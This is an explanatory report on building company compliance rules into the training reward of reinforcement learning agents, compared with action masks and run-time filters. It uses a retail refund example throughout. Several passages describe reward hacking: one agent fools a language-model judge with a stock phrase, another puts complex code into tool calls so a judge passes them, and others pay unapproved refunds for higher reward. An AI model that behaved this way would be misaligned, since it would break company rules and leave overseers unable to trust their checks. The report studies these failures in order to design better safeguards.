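# Building company compliance rules into the reward of reinforcement learning agents, compared with filtering their actions

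## What does it mean to put a company's rules into an agent's reward?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment and receives a number that measures how well it did. The training procedure then adjusts the agent so that it gets high numbers more often. Developers first applied the method to games and robots, and now also apply it to language models that use software tools to do clerical work, such as looking up an order or rebooking a flight.

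Work of that kind comes with rules. A firm that trains an agent can lower its training score whenever it breaks a rule, so that the agent learns to comply. Or the firm can leave the score unchanged and check the agent's actions at run time, either by narrowing the options before the agent chooses or by blocking a bad choice before it is carried out.

Suppose an online retailer has a customer-service agent that can read orders, write to customers, change account details and issue refunds. The agent must follow two company rules, meaning requirements in the firm's written policies. A refund above $200 needs a manager's approval on record, and the agent must check the customer's identity before any account change. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a very similar rule for a support-desk agent, which may offer a small goodwill credit but needs approval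 from Finance for anything larger.

### States, actions, rewards and two kinds of "policy"

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes the basic loop. At every step the agent chooses an action, the environment changes in response, and the agent receives a reward and an observation of the new state. For the refund agent, the state covers the conversation so far, the order database and any approvals on file. An action is a message to the customer or a call to a tool, such as "refund $350 to the original card". A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in one run of a task.

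The task reward is the score for getting the work done, and it often arrives late. Liu (2025), in *Optimizing Conversational Product Recommendation via Reinforcement Learning*, points out that in a sales conversation the reward that matters, whether the customer bought the product, may come only at the end. If the agent sent twenty messages, it then has to learn from that one number which of them helped.

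"Policy" has two meanings in this literature. *Reinforcement Learning* (Barto) defines it as the rule the agent uses to select actions, a function that gives each possible action a probability in each state. In a company, a policy is a document, and *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of customer-service agents, gives the agent a "domain policy" written in ordinary prose. In this report, "learned policy" means the trained function and "company rules" means the document's requirements.

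A company rule can forbid an unapproved $350 refund outright, but a learned policy can only make that refund improbable, because the usual kind of neural network gives every available action some probability above zero.

### How training moves the probabilities

Most of the training methods discussed here are policy-gradient methods. After the agent acts and receives a reward, they adjust the network's parameters so that actions that led to a good result become more likely. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives a toy example with four actions, each with probability 0.25. The agent picks the first and earns a reward of 1. The update raises that action's score by 0.75 times the step size and lowers each of the other three by 0.25 times the step size. In practice, the algorithm first subtracts an average, or baseline, from the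 reward, so that above-average results raise an action's probability and below-average results lower it.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, gets its baseline by repetition. The method comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which used it on mathematics problems. The agent attempts the same task several times (64 times per question in that work), and the algorithm scores each attempt against the others:

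advantage of attempt *i* = (reward of *i* − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes everything the agent did in that attempt more likely. Earlier methods trained a second large network to estimate the baseline, but GRPO does not use this second network.

Suppose a customer wants $350 back for a broken lamp and no manager has approved it. The retailer's training score is 1 for a refund paid during the conversation, 0.6 for a request properly sent to a manager, and 0 for a conversation that goes nowhere. Four attempts might come out like this, first with the task reward alone and then with a compliance penalty, an amount subtracted for breaking a rule, set at 1:

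| Attempt | Task reward | Advantage | Reward after penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays $350 at once | 1.0 | +0.86 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Asks for a photo, then pays $350 | 1.0 | +0.86 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Sends the request to a manager | 0.6 | −0.12 | 0.6 | +1.73 |
| Gives up | 0 | −1.59 | 0 | −0.58 |

Training on the task reward alone makes the unapproved refund more likely and the correct route slightly less likely, because the rule-breaking attempts earn more reward than the best compliant one. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) calls this a profitable violation. Microsoft's *ADR-0024*, a design record for software that trains agents by reinforcement learning, gives this as a reason for penalising violations during training, since ordinary training rewards breaking a rule if doing so gets more tasks done.

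If the agent pays the $350 right away in all four attempts, they all score the same, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing, with or without the penalty. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of the method. So unless some attempts already differ from the rest, a penalty of this form can't teach the agent to ask the manager.

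A more careful task reward would not necessarily catch the violation either. In τ-bench, the score depends on the final state of the database and on what the agent told the customer. The refund looks the same in the database whether or not anyone checked the requester's identity. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can earn full marks after issuing a return without the confirmation that the rules require. *RLVP* (2026) criticizes outcome-only rewards in general for the same reason, and one of its examples is acting before authentication.

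### One forbidden refund, three designs

Now put the lamp customer in front of an agent whose most probable next action is the $350 refund.

With a **compliance penalty**, the agent can issue the refund in a simulated shop during training, but its training score drops if a compliance check finds a refund above $200 with no approval on file. The check is a program or a second model that decides whether a trajectory broke a rule. Over many conversations, the agent becomes less likely to pay in states without an approval and more likely to write to the manager. The penalty changes the agent's preferences, which are stored in the network's parameters, so the check can be removed once training ends. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), classifies safety terms in the reward as soft constraints, meaning that the agent can still try any action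 and usually settles into safer behaviour, but without a formal guarantee. The survey notes in particular that trained agents struggle in situations unlike those they met in training.

An **action mask** removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. The agent can still message the customer, ask the manager, or refund up to $200. Huang and Ontañón show that a masked action receives no training signal, so the agent never learns that the unapproved refund is bad.

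In their experiment, agents gathered resources in a small strategy game. With the mask, they averaged a score of 40 on the largest map. When the researchers removed the mask after training, the average fell to about 17, and the agents made roughly 150 invalid selections per game, in games of at most 200 steps. These numbers do not carry over to the retailer, because an invalid selection only wasted a move, while an unapproved refund costs money. But the mechanism does carry over, since an agent trained with a mask can rely on it instead of learning to avoid the actions it blocks.

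A **run-time filter**, or gate, checks an action after the agent has chosen it and changes what gets executed. When the agent proposes the $350 refund, the filter looks for an approval, finds none, and blocks the call or sends it back. Without the filter, the original proposal would go straight to the payment system. *LedgerAgent*, a 2026 system by Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, filters the actions of customer-service agents. Before any call that alters a record, coded rules return a verdict of allow, revise or block. A "revise" verdict tells the model which rule it broke, so the agent may well do better on its next turn, but the model's weights don't change. Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, lists among the drawbacks of a gate that the model behind it keeps attempting the same forbidden calls.

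Leaving the filter on during training does not necessarily solve this problem. Alshiekh and colleagues consider what reward an agent should receive when it proposes an unsafe action and the filter substitutes a safe one. If the agent receives the reward for the safe action, proposing the forbidden refund may become part of its best available strategy, since the filter always replaces it. If the agent is punished, it learns to avoid the proposal, but its final policy may still include some unsafe actions. In both cases, they conclude that the filter has to stay on after training.

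A filter on tool calls also misses violations that involve no tool call. In the support-desk task from the enterprise benchmark, the agent answers wrongly if it promises the customer the large refund or claims that it has passed the request to Finance. In either case, there is no refund call to block. A compliance check that reads the agent's messages can catch this, and its result can be used in a penalty or a filter. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) trains a support agent with such a check, in which a model compares the agent's answers with a rulebook. In one case, about a referral scheme, a tool may show the agent the inviter's bonus when the customer is the invited friend. Repeating the figure to the customer would be truthful but would break the disclosure rules.

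### Three kinds of rule

How hard a rule is to enforce depends largely on how much the compliance check has to look at.

Some rules forbid an action outright under stated conditions. For example, the retail rules in τ-bench require refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A single proposed call and the order record are enough to tell whether a refund breaks this rule. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this rule in its instructions but still tried to send a refund to a PayPal account because the customer insisted.

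Other rules, including both of the retailer's, require an earlier step. Reading an order or changing an address is harmless in itself but becomes a violation if the identity check has not happened yet. Kamath and colleagues describe a test in which an agent, despite a guardrail model meant to enforce the rules, opened a customer's order and disclosed its details without confirming who was asking. Their formal version of the rule requires that the check succeeded and that the person identified owns the order. Similarly, the approval rule must require that the manager approved this customer's refund, not someone else's.

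Other rules depend on the whole history. Suppose the $200 limit applies to each order, and the agent pays the lamp customer $175 twice. Each payment is under the limit, but the $350 total breaks the rule. Shen builds training tasks on this pattern, with a single allowance for paid computing requests across all accounts, so the agent can't avoid the limit by spreading requests among them. Later events can also cancel an approval. In some of Shen's workflows, editing a document does this, much as a manager's approval of a $250 refund would lapse if the customer added another item and the total became $400. A later repair does not erase an earlier breach, so if approval arrives after the money has gone, the trajectory still contains a violation.

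A history rule may also require something to happen afterwards, such as a written confirmation after every refund. This is hard for a filter to enforce, because it can stop the agent from closing the ticket but cannot write the confirmation. Alshiekh and colleagues limit their method to rules of the form "something bad should never happen", where a violation shows up at a definite moment. A penalty calculated at the end of the trajectory can count the missing confirmation.

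Engineers can make many history rules easier to check by keeping a record. If the system stores a running total of refunds for each order, the check only has to read that number, and the rule works like a plain prohibition. *LedgerAgent* is named after such a record, which stores what the agent's tools have returned.

### Can the filter come off?

The central question is whether learned compliance can replace external enforcement or only reduce the need for it. The retailer has reasons to hope for replacement. Yu notes that a gate delays every call and blocks legitimate work where its rules are stricter than the task requires. An agent that never proposes the unapproved refund would spare the customer a refused attempt and the company the work of maintaining a gate.

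Yu proposes training the agent on the gate's verdicts and keeping the gate as a backstop that rarely has to act, which is more modest than replacing it. How much the gate is still needed depends on the stakes. One unapproved refund in a thousand conversations might cost the retailer less than running the gate, but the same rate would be intolerable for large bank transfers.

Finding out which answer holds requires measuring the agent with the filter off. Kamath and colleagues report that, with their run-time enforcement, every model they tested complied with the rules 100% of the time. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 77.4% of the time and GPT-5 83.7%. The enforcement produced the perfect score, and would have done so even for a model that had learned nothing about the rules.

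## How is a written rule turned into a number the agent learns from?

Under the retailer's refund rule, a refund above $200 needs a manager's approval on record. A training procedure can't use the written rule directly because it needs a number for each attempt. Someone therefore has to decide what the rule means in every situation the agent might meet, write a program that detects breaches, and set the penalty for a breach.

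The meaning comes first. Does the limit apply to one payment or to everything paid out on an order? Does an approval for $250 cover a refund of $260? Suppose the retailer decides that the limit applies to the order's total, and that the approval must cover the full total and come before the payment. The compliance check is then a short program that reads through the trajectory:

1. At each refund, add the amount to the running total for that order.
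2. If the total is above $200, look for an earlier approval for the same order and at least that amount.
3. If there is none, record a violation.

The reward term can be as simple as subtracting 1 from the task reward for each recorded violation.

Formal policy languages help with the first of these jobs. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) uses one in which each rule is written as a permission or an obligation and marked as strict or as a default with exceptions. The policy writer can also rank defaults that conflict. The refund rule would become a default that forbids refunds above $200 and a second, higher-ranked default that permits approved ones. If nobody ranks the two, the policy is ambiguous, which the language's tools can detect. Penalties can also grow with the offence. In the paper's driving example, the agent gets 1 penalty point for speeding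 by less than 10 mph, 2 points for 10 to 19 and 3 points for 20 or more. A retailer could likewise penalize an unapproved $2,000 refund more than a $210 one. The paper's agent uses the rules to plan and does not learn by reinforcement, but translating the rules is much the same work.

The check may also depend on facts the agent doesn't have. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies actions that look valid, and that the user asked for, but that break a company rule because of information the agent can't see. If the check can read the approvals table and the agent can't, the penalty will look random to the agent. At most, the agent can learn a blunt habit, such as never refunding more than $200. The retailer would do better to give the agent a tool for looking up approvals.

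### Six ways to compute the reward

There are several ways to turn the check's list of violations into a reward. The table below compares three attempts at the lamp refund, each with a task reward of 1. The first follows every rule, the second skips the manager's approval, and the third skips both the approval and the written confirmation that should follow a refund. The penalties and weights are illustrative.

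| Form | Calculation | All rules kept | No approval | No approval, no confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty per violation | task − 1 for each | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| One penalty per trajectory | task − 1 if there is any | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Severity table | task − 1 for approval, − 0.1 for confirmation | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Bonus for required steps | task + 0.5 for each step taken | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Multiplicative gate | task × 0.5 if there is any | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
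| Weighted score alone | share of rule weight kept (identity 4, approval 5, confirmation 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

With a single penalty per trajectory, an agent that has already paid an unapproved refund has no reason to send the confirmation email. A penalty per violation gives it a reason to send the email, but penalizes a missing email as heavily as a missing approval. The severity table corrects this, but requires agreement on how severe each violation is.

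GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so only the differences in reward between those attempts matter. If the task requires a step, a bonus of 0.5 for taking it has the same effect as a penalty of 0.5 for skipping it. The two differ when the step isn't needed. For example, if a $20 refund doesn't need a manager's approval but the agent still gets a bonus for requesting it, the agent will learn to request it anyway.

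The gate reduces the reward by a percentage instead of a fixed amount, so a violation does not lower the reward for an attempt that would have scored zero.

### What the default numbers in Microsoft's toolkit reward

In Microsoft's *RL Training Governance*, a tutorial for the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, a rule engine checks each action and grades any violation by severity. By default, a critical violation subtracts 100 points from the reward, a high one 50, a medium one 10 and a low one 1. The default task reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a run without violations gets a bonus of 5. The toolkit then clips the total to between −100 and 100.

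| Attempt | Task reward | Bonus | Penalty | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds, no violation | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Gives up, no violation | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Succeeds, one low violation | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Succeeds, one high violation | 1 | 0 | −50 | −49 |
| Succeeds, one critical violation | 1 | 0 | −100 | −99 |
| Succeeds, two critical violations | 1 | 0 | −200 | −100 (floor) |

An agent that gives up without breaking a rule gets five-sixths of the best possible score, which is more than an agent gets for finishing the job with one minor lapse. In a GRPO group that contains the first attempt, the second and two copies of the fourth, the advantages are +1.02, +0.98, −1.00 and −1.00. Training would therefore encourage giving up almost as strongly as solving the customer's problem. Finishing the task makes a large difference to the advantages only when every attempt in the group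 is clean, because dividing by the group's standard deviation then magnifies the difference between 5 and 6.

The tutorial's sample training loop further increases the weight of the bonus relative to the task. It scores each action separately, so it adds the bonus at every clean step. Fifty clean actions earn 250 points from the bonus and at most 50 from the task. An engineer might not notice, because the progress log prints a different reward, which the training environment calculates with its own settings.

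The floor causes a separate problem because it limits the penalty for further violations. One critical violation brings a successful run to −99, one point above the floor. A second lowers the score by only that point, and a third does not lower it at all. In Microsoft's design record, the environment ends the episode at a critical violation, which limits the damage. However, two high violations also bring a successful run to −99, and they do not end the episode.

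For early training, the tutorial suggests stricter penalties of 200 points for a critical violation and 100 for a high one, but it leaves the floor at −100. A successful run then scores −100 with a critical violation and −99 with a high one, so the two are penalized almost equally. Users can switch the floor off, and probably should if they raise the penalties.

### Making sure that compliance comes first

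A reward can also guarantee that every compliant result beats every non-compliant one. Rana and Ivanov (2026), in *Anchor*, built 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, a widely used business-software package, and scored the records that the agent left behind. The score runs from 0 to 100:

- 0.25*c*, if any constraint fails
- 0.25*c* + 0.60*o* + 0.15*h*, if every constraint passes

Here *c* is the percentage of constraint checks passed, *o* measures how close the plan comes to the best possible one, and *h* is a score for record-keeping. The constraints include customer budgets, delivery deadlines and limits on what each supplier can provide.

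If a task has 100 constraint checks and the agent's plan fails one, the plan scores 24.75, however much money it saves. A plan that passes all 100 scores at least 25, even if it is wasteful and badly documented. Under this formula, a plan that breaks a constraint always scores below one that breaks none. A plan that fails one check still scores higher than one that fails twenty, so training can favor the better attempt even when none passes every check. That would happen often, since the frontier models in the study satisfied every constraint in only 25.9% of trials.

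In some tasks, unchanged records would pass many of the checks, so the scoring program sets the whole reward to zero if the agent hasn't changed anything. An agent that did nothing scored zero on all 300 tasks.

The guarantee covers only the rules classified as constraints. Two of the checks test whether the agent invoiced an order it should have rejected and whether it altered unrelated records. Both count as record-keeping, so failing them lowers the score by at most 15 points out of 100. A finance department might well consider them more important than the rule on a supplier's minimum order.

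*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* uses a softer design for its support agent. The model that checks answers against the rulebook gives each one a compliance score *g* between 0 and 1. The training program then multiplies the rest of the reward by 0.4 + 0.6*g*, so even an answer with the worst violation keeps 40% of that reward. With this multiplier, a separate evaluation model flagged 17.2% of answers for unsupported statements or broken rules, down from 26.7% without it. The agent also answered in 79.8% of cases, up from 70.0%, so the improvement did not come from declining to answer more often.

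The researchers later replaced the single score *g* with ten yes-or-no checks, which they drew from expert reviews of 674 answers. Each check has a weight between 0.1 and 0.5, with 0.5 for disclosing restricted information. The weights of the failed checks add up to a severity *v*, capped at 1, and the multiplier becomes 0.4 + 0.6(1 − *v*). With the rest of the reward unchanged, the share of flagged answers fell from 12.3% to 8.1%, and the share of outcomes that addressed the customer's need rose from 60.5% to 70.5%. Several things changed at once, including a new penalty for missing the customer's intent, so the experiment can't show which check caused the improvement.

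Despite these results, the formula can score an answer that breaks a rule above one that complies. One disclosure breach gives a multiplier of 0.7. Leaving aside a small bonus for looking things up, an accurate and complete answer that leaks the inviter's bonus scores 0.70, while an accurate, compliant answer that covers half of the expected points scores 0.65. The cap also has the same effect as Microsoft's floor, because after two breaches of weight 0.5, a third adds no penalty.

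### How a good average hides a serious breach

Some designs score compliance as a whole. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, give each rule a weight and define the compliance score of a trajectory as

*C* = 1 − (total weight of the violated rules ÷ total weight of all rules)

A trajectory that breaks no rules scores 1, and one that breaks every rule scores 0. *C* is useful for training because it gives partial credit. The agent learned nothing from the four identical scores in the earlier example, but with *C*, an attempt that checks the customer's identity and skips the approval gets a different score from one that skips both. Elkoussy and Perez make *C* half of their training reward and split the rest between a correct final answer and similarity to a model run.

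The same averaging can hide the most serious violation. In one of their worked examples, the weights add up to 46.5, so breaking a single rule of weight 1 leaves a score of 0.978. The score would be the same if that rule were the refund approval and the retailer lost $350.

Raising the approval rule's weight has a limited effect, because the rule must weigh as much as all the others together before breaking it alone lowers *C* to 0.5. The penalty also shrinks as the company adds rules. If the retailer has ten rules of equal weight, skipping the approval lowers *C* by 0.1. If the legal department adds forty more of the same weight, skipping it lowers *C* by only 0.02, though nobody decided that unapproved refunds had become less serious.

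Rules that never apply make this worse. "Every refund needs a confirmation" holds trivially in a conversation without refunds, and *C* counts it as a rule kept. Elkoussy and Perez limit the problem by generating a separate set of rules for each task. Rana and Ivanov's checks return "not applicable" in such cases, and the average excludes those results. A company that wants to give partial credit without hiding breaches can combine the two designs, using a weighted score for minor rules and a cap like Anchor's for rules that must not be broken.

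### Rules that unfold over time

Both refund rules depend on the order of events. Temporal logic, a notation for such rules, adds operators like "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The approval rule becomes "no large refund until there is an approval", and the confirmation rule becomes "always, if there is a refund, then eventually there is a confirmation". Elkoussy and Perez write rules about tool calls this way. A program can detect a breach of a rule like the approval rule as soon as it occurs, but it can detect a breach of one like the confirmation rule only once the run is over.

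Software can translate such a formula into an automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed set of states and changes state as events arrive. The automaton for the approval rule has three states: waiting, approved and breached. It starts in waiting. An approval moves it to approved, and a change to the order moves it back to waiting. A large refund while it is in the waiting state moves it to breached.

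De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, attach automata like this, which they call restraining bolts, to a reinforcement learning agent. The bolt tracks the history and gives the agent extra reward when that history satisfies the rule. It also shows the agent the automaton's current state, which an agent that decides from the current situation alone needs in order to behave differently before and after an approval. Standard learning algorithms then apply, because the best behaviour in this enlarged problem is also the best behaviour under the original, history-based reward.

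The agent doesn't need all the information the bolt has. In one of their examples, a robot that serves drinks at a party must not give alcohol to minors, but only the bolt has access to the guests' ages. They therefore claim only that the agent learns to conform "as much as possible".

In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan found a flaw in rewarding agents for compliance. They tested the method in a small game in which a merchant gathers wood and ore and carries them to market past bandits. When they added a rule against cutting trees, the merchant earned the compliance reward at every step on which it cut no tree. It could collect the reward just by staying in the game, so it got stuck in cycles.

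Their arithmetic for a small map shows that tuning the reward would not have helped. The reward per step had to exceed about 103 points for the merchant to leave the tree alone, but stay below about 60 for it to finish the journey instead of lingering among the bandits. The clean-step bonus in Microsoft's sample loop creates the same kind of incentive to linger.

So Neufeld and colleagues reversed the restraining bolt, using an automaton that recognises violations. The bolt gives the agent a penalty when a violation occurs and nothing otherwise. The automaton resets after each violation. Without the reset, the merchant would receive the same penalty whether or not it broke the rule again, and it did not avoid the second dangerous area.

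Separate penalties can also handle duties that arise only after a breach. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of a medicine cabinet that ought to be full; if it isn't, someone ought to order supplies next. Similarly, the retailer's agent should never pay an unapproved refund, but if it does, it should tell the manager immediately. A single formula that requires both is violated as soon as the agent pays, so it gives the agent no reason to report the payment.

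In the merchant game, the merchant lost 5 points for entering a dangerous area and another 120 for refusing to hand over the goods during an attack. The merchant had to pass through one dangerous area, where it handed over the goods. It then went around the next one, which it could avoid.

If the designer rewarded the report instead, and the bonus exceeded the penalty for the refund, the agent would gain net reward by breaking the rule and reporting it.

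An exception to a rule can be written as a reward that cancels the penalty. Neufeld and colleagues deducted 100 points for cutting a tree and gave 100 back if the merchant had no wood yet, and the merchant cut exactly one. A retailer could exempt recalled products from the approval rule in the same way. Penalties can also express deadlines. With a penalty for reaching the market after sunset, the merchant chose a shorter and less profitable route. The researchers tested these rules in a small grid world and found the penalties by trial and error. Their follow-up, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), uses an algorithm to choose the weights and lets designers rank the rules.

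### Programs and language models as checkers

Each of these formulas can be no more reliable than the check that supplies its input. When the check is a program, it returns the same result for the same trajectory every time, and engineers can read the code to see why. Programs suit rules about amounts, dates and approvals, where the facts are stored in a database.

An agent can still fool the check if it can write to the fields the check reads. In Anchor's tasks, the agent fills in the price on each purchase order, so it could seem to save money by typing a low number. Rana and Ivanov's program ignores that field and calculates spending from the supplier's actual price. The retailer's check should likewise take approvals from the manager's system, never from a note the agent wrote.

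A program can also consistently enforce the wrong thing. Rana and Ivanov generate the instructions, starting data, model solution and checks from one specification, so these parts can't become inconsistent. They acknowledge that any business rule missing from the specification will also be missing from everything derived from it.

Many company rules concern what the agent tells people, and a firm usually needs a language model to judge compliance with them. These judges make mistakes, and so do the people used to test them. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* compares its evaluation judge with human reviewers on 1,025 answers. The judge caught 74% of the answers that at least one reviewer had marked as wrong, and 83% of the answers it flagged had also been flagged by a reviewer. The researchers then checked all 291 disagreements by hand. In 103 cases the judge had missed a real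 error, and in another 70 the reviewers had objected to currency symbols that their annotation software had garbled.

The pattern of errors affects training more than their number does. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of studies on faulty reward signals, describes one study in which training withstood random reversal of up to 40% of the verdicts, although one model collapsed at 30%. Unlike random errors, a consistent error gives the agent something to exploit if it happens to find the trigger. In one of the reviewed studies, an agent found that its judge always accepted the phrase "Thought Process:", which eventually made up 94% of its outputs. In another, training collapsed in five of ten runs, and most of the wrongly accepted outputs were empty. In the study that compared programmed rules with a judge, the rules did less damage. Their errors lowered the agent's final score, while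 the judge's score drifted away from the true one.

A better judge reduces the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with two different judges. The weaker judge matched a reference panel's verdicts 76–82% of the time, and the stronger one 92%. Under the weaker judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Under the stronger judge, the two scores rose together. Because the training reward rises in both cases, a company that trains against a judge also needs a separate evaluator that is never used in training.

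Most practical systems will mix the two kinds of check. The ten checks for the support agent use a model to answer narrow yes-or-no questions and ordinary code to handle some of the privacy rules. An agent can still exploit a weakness in either kind. *Gaia2* (2026), a set of test environments for agents, combines programmed checks with a language-model judge. When its developers used the combination as a training reward, the agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its tool calls, which caused the judge to pass them by mistake. Adding a check on the output's style stopped this.

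Gaia2 also describes a way to test a checker before training starts. Developers take a run known to be correct, make changes that should or should not affect the verdict, and see whether the checker responds correctly. The retailer could start with a properly approved $350 refund. Deleting the approval, moving it to after the payment or attaching it to another customer's order should each produce a violation, but rewording the confirmation email should not.

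## How large must the penalty be, and when is a constraint better?

In the lamp example, the unapproved refund earned 1.0 and the referral to a manager 0.6, so a penalty of 1 made the referral the better choice. A penalty of 0.3 would have been too small, because the refund would still have earned 0.7, more than the referral's 0.6.

Shen derives the general condition. A flat compliance penalty lowers the reward of every rule-breaking trajectory by the same amount and leaves the compliant ones alone, so the best strategy is a compliant one exactly when

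penalty > best violating reward − best compliant reward

For the lamp, the threshold is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, and a penalty of exactly 0.4 produces a tie. Instead of raising the penalty, the retailer could lower the threshold to 0.1 by scoring a proper referral to the manager at 0.9.

Designers seldom know the best reward an agent can earn by breaking a rule or by complying with it, but bounds on the two are enough. Each of Shen's tasks comes with a compliant reference run and a violating run that earns more than a proven upper limit on compliant rewards, which shows that breaking the rule can earn more than complying. To set a penalty, designers instead need an upper limit on what a violation could earn and the reward from an actual compliant run. If task rewards can't exceed 1 and a known compliant run earns 0.6, no violation can gain more than 0.4. The gap differs from task to task, so a single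 penalty for all of them has to exceed the largest gap.

Even when the penalty is above the threshold, training can make violations more likely for a while. With a penalty of 0.5, the four lamp attempts from earlier (two unapproved refunds, one referral and one that gives up) score 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0, an average of 0.4. Both refunds are above average, so GRPO makes them more likely, though less strongly than the referral. The effect fades once the agent stops giving up, because the average then rises above 0.5. In this group, the penalty would have to exceed 0.7 for training to discourage the refunds immediately.

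### Missed violations and repeated ones

The threshold of 0.4 assumes that the compliance check catches every violation. If it catches only half of them, at random, a penalty of 0.8 lowers the agent's reward by 0.4 per violation on average, so the penalty must exceed 0.8. In general, the threshold is the gain from the violation divided by the probability of detection.

False alarms raise the minimum penalty further. Suppose the same check also wrongly flags one referral in ten. With a penalty of *p*, the refund is worth 1 − 0.5*p* on average and the referral 0.6 − 0.1*p*, so the referral is worth more only when *p* exceeds 1. False alarms also limit how large the penalty can be. Giving up earns 0 and, if it never sets off the check, is worth more than the referral once *p* exceeds 6. Too large a penalty can therefore teach an agent to do nothing, even with only a few false alarms.

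All of this assumes that the check misses violations at random. If it never detects refunds paid as store credit, the agent can break the rule that way without being penalized, so no penalty is large enough to deter it.

The gain from breaking a rule can also grow within one conversation. In Shen's computing task, each request beyond the authorised allowance produces more real output, but the penalty is a single flat amount per trajectory. The retailer would face the same problem with a customer who wants refunds on several expensive items, if each unapproved refund earned 0.4 more than a referral:

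| Unapproved refunds | Extra task reward | Net gain, one penalty of 1 per conversation | Net gain, a penalty of 1 per refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | +0.2 | −1.8 |
| 5 | 2.0 | +1.0 | −3.0 |

With the flat penalty, the agent loses reward overall by making one unapproved refund but gains by making three. Shen's condition still holds, but the best violating trajectory is now the one with the most breaches, so the threshold rises from 0.4 to 2.0 for a customer with five items. A penalty for each unapproved refund keeps the threshold at 0.4 however many items there are.

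### Stating a limit instead of a price

A penalty puts a price on violations, and the violation rate is whatever results from that price. A company could instead state the rate it will accept and let the training procedure find the price. The standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds to the usual states, actions and rewards one or more further quantities, with limits on their expected totals:

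maximise expected task reward, subject to expected violations ≤ *d*

The number *d* is the constraint level. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) count a trajectory as 1 if it breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't. The expected total is then the share of trajectories that break the rule, so a manager can read *d* = 0.01 as "at most 1% of conversations may break the rule".

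The usual solution method combines the goal and the limit in a single expression, the Lagrangian:

expected task reward − λ × (violation rate − *d*)

The multiplier λ does the work of the compliance penalty, but it changes during training. After each batch of attempts, the program measures the violation rate and updates the multiplier:

new λ = old λ + step size × (measured violation rate − *d*), or 0 if the result is negative

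The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for violations, which rises while violations exceed the limit and can fall once the agent is safely within it.

Suppose the retailer starts with a penalty of λ = 0, a step size of 0.1 and a limit of 1%, and the agent pays without approval in 80% of conversations. Each batch raises λ by 0.1 × (0.80 − 0.01) = 0.079. After five batches λ is 0.395 and violating the rule still earns more than a referral, but after six it is 0.474 and the referral earns more. With a limit this tight, the penalty falls much more slowly than it rises. Even if the agent then stops violating altogether, λ drops by only 0.001 per batch and takes 74 batches to return to 0.4.

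The method is appealing in practice because nobody had to know the threshold of 0.4 in advance. This is especially useful when a company has many rules and can't estimate how much the agent would gain by breaking each one. Each rule gets its own limit and multiplier.

### Why a fixed price can miss a 1% limit

With the lamp numbers, an agent that pays without approval in 1% of conversations and refers the rest to a manager earns

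0.01 × 1.0 + 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.604

This is the most it can earn within the limit. No fixed price singles out this behaviour, as the scores after the penalty show:

| Violation rate | Expected task reward | Score at price 0.3 | Score at price 0.4 | Score at price 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1% | 0.604 | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.599 |
| 50% | 0.800 | 0.650 | 0.600 | 0.550 |
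| 100% | 1.000 | 0.700 | 0.600 | 0.500 |

The agent gets the most reward by violating the rule every time if the penalty is below 0.4, and by never violating it if the penalty is above 0.4. At exactly 0.4, every violation rate gets the same reward, so the agent has no reason to settle on a rate of 1%.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, makes the same point in general terms. An ordinary decision process always has a best strategy that doesn't randomise, but the best strategy under a constraint may have to. Combining the rewards in fixed proportions turns the constrained problem back into an ordinary one, so maximising the total may produce one of the extreme strategies instead of the mix that the constraint requires. The post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who chooses among all three moves at random, every strategy does equally well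 on average, so knowing how the opponent plays gives no reason to randomise too.

According to the post, companies are also unlikely to want randomised decisions. If chance determines what each customer sees, the company will find it hard to explain or reproduce any one decision. At the retailer, two customers with identical broken lamps could be treated differently by chance.

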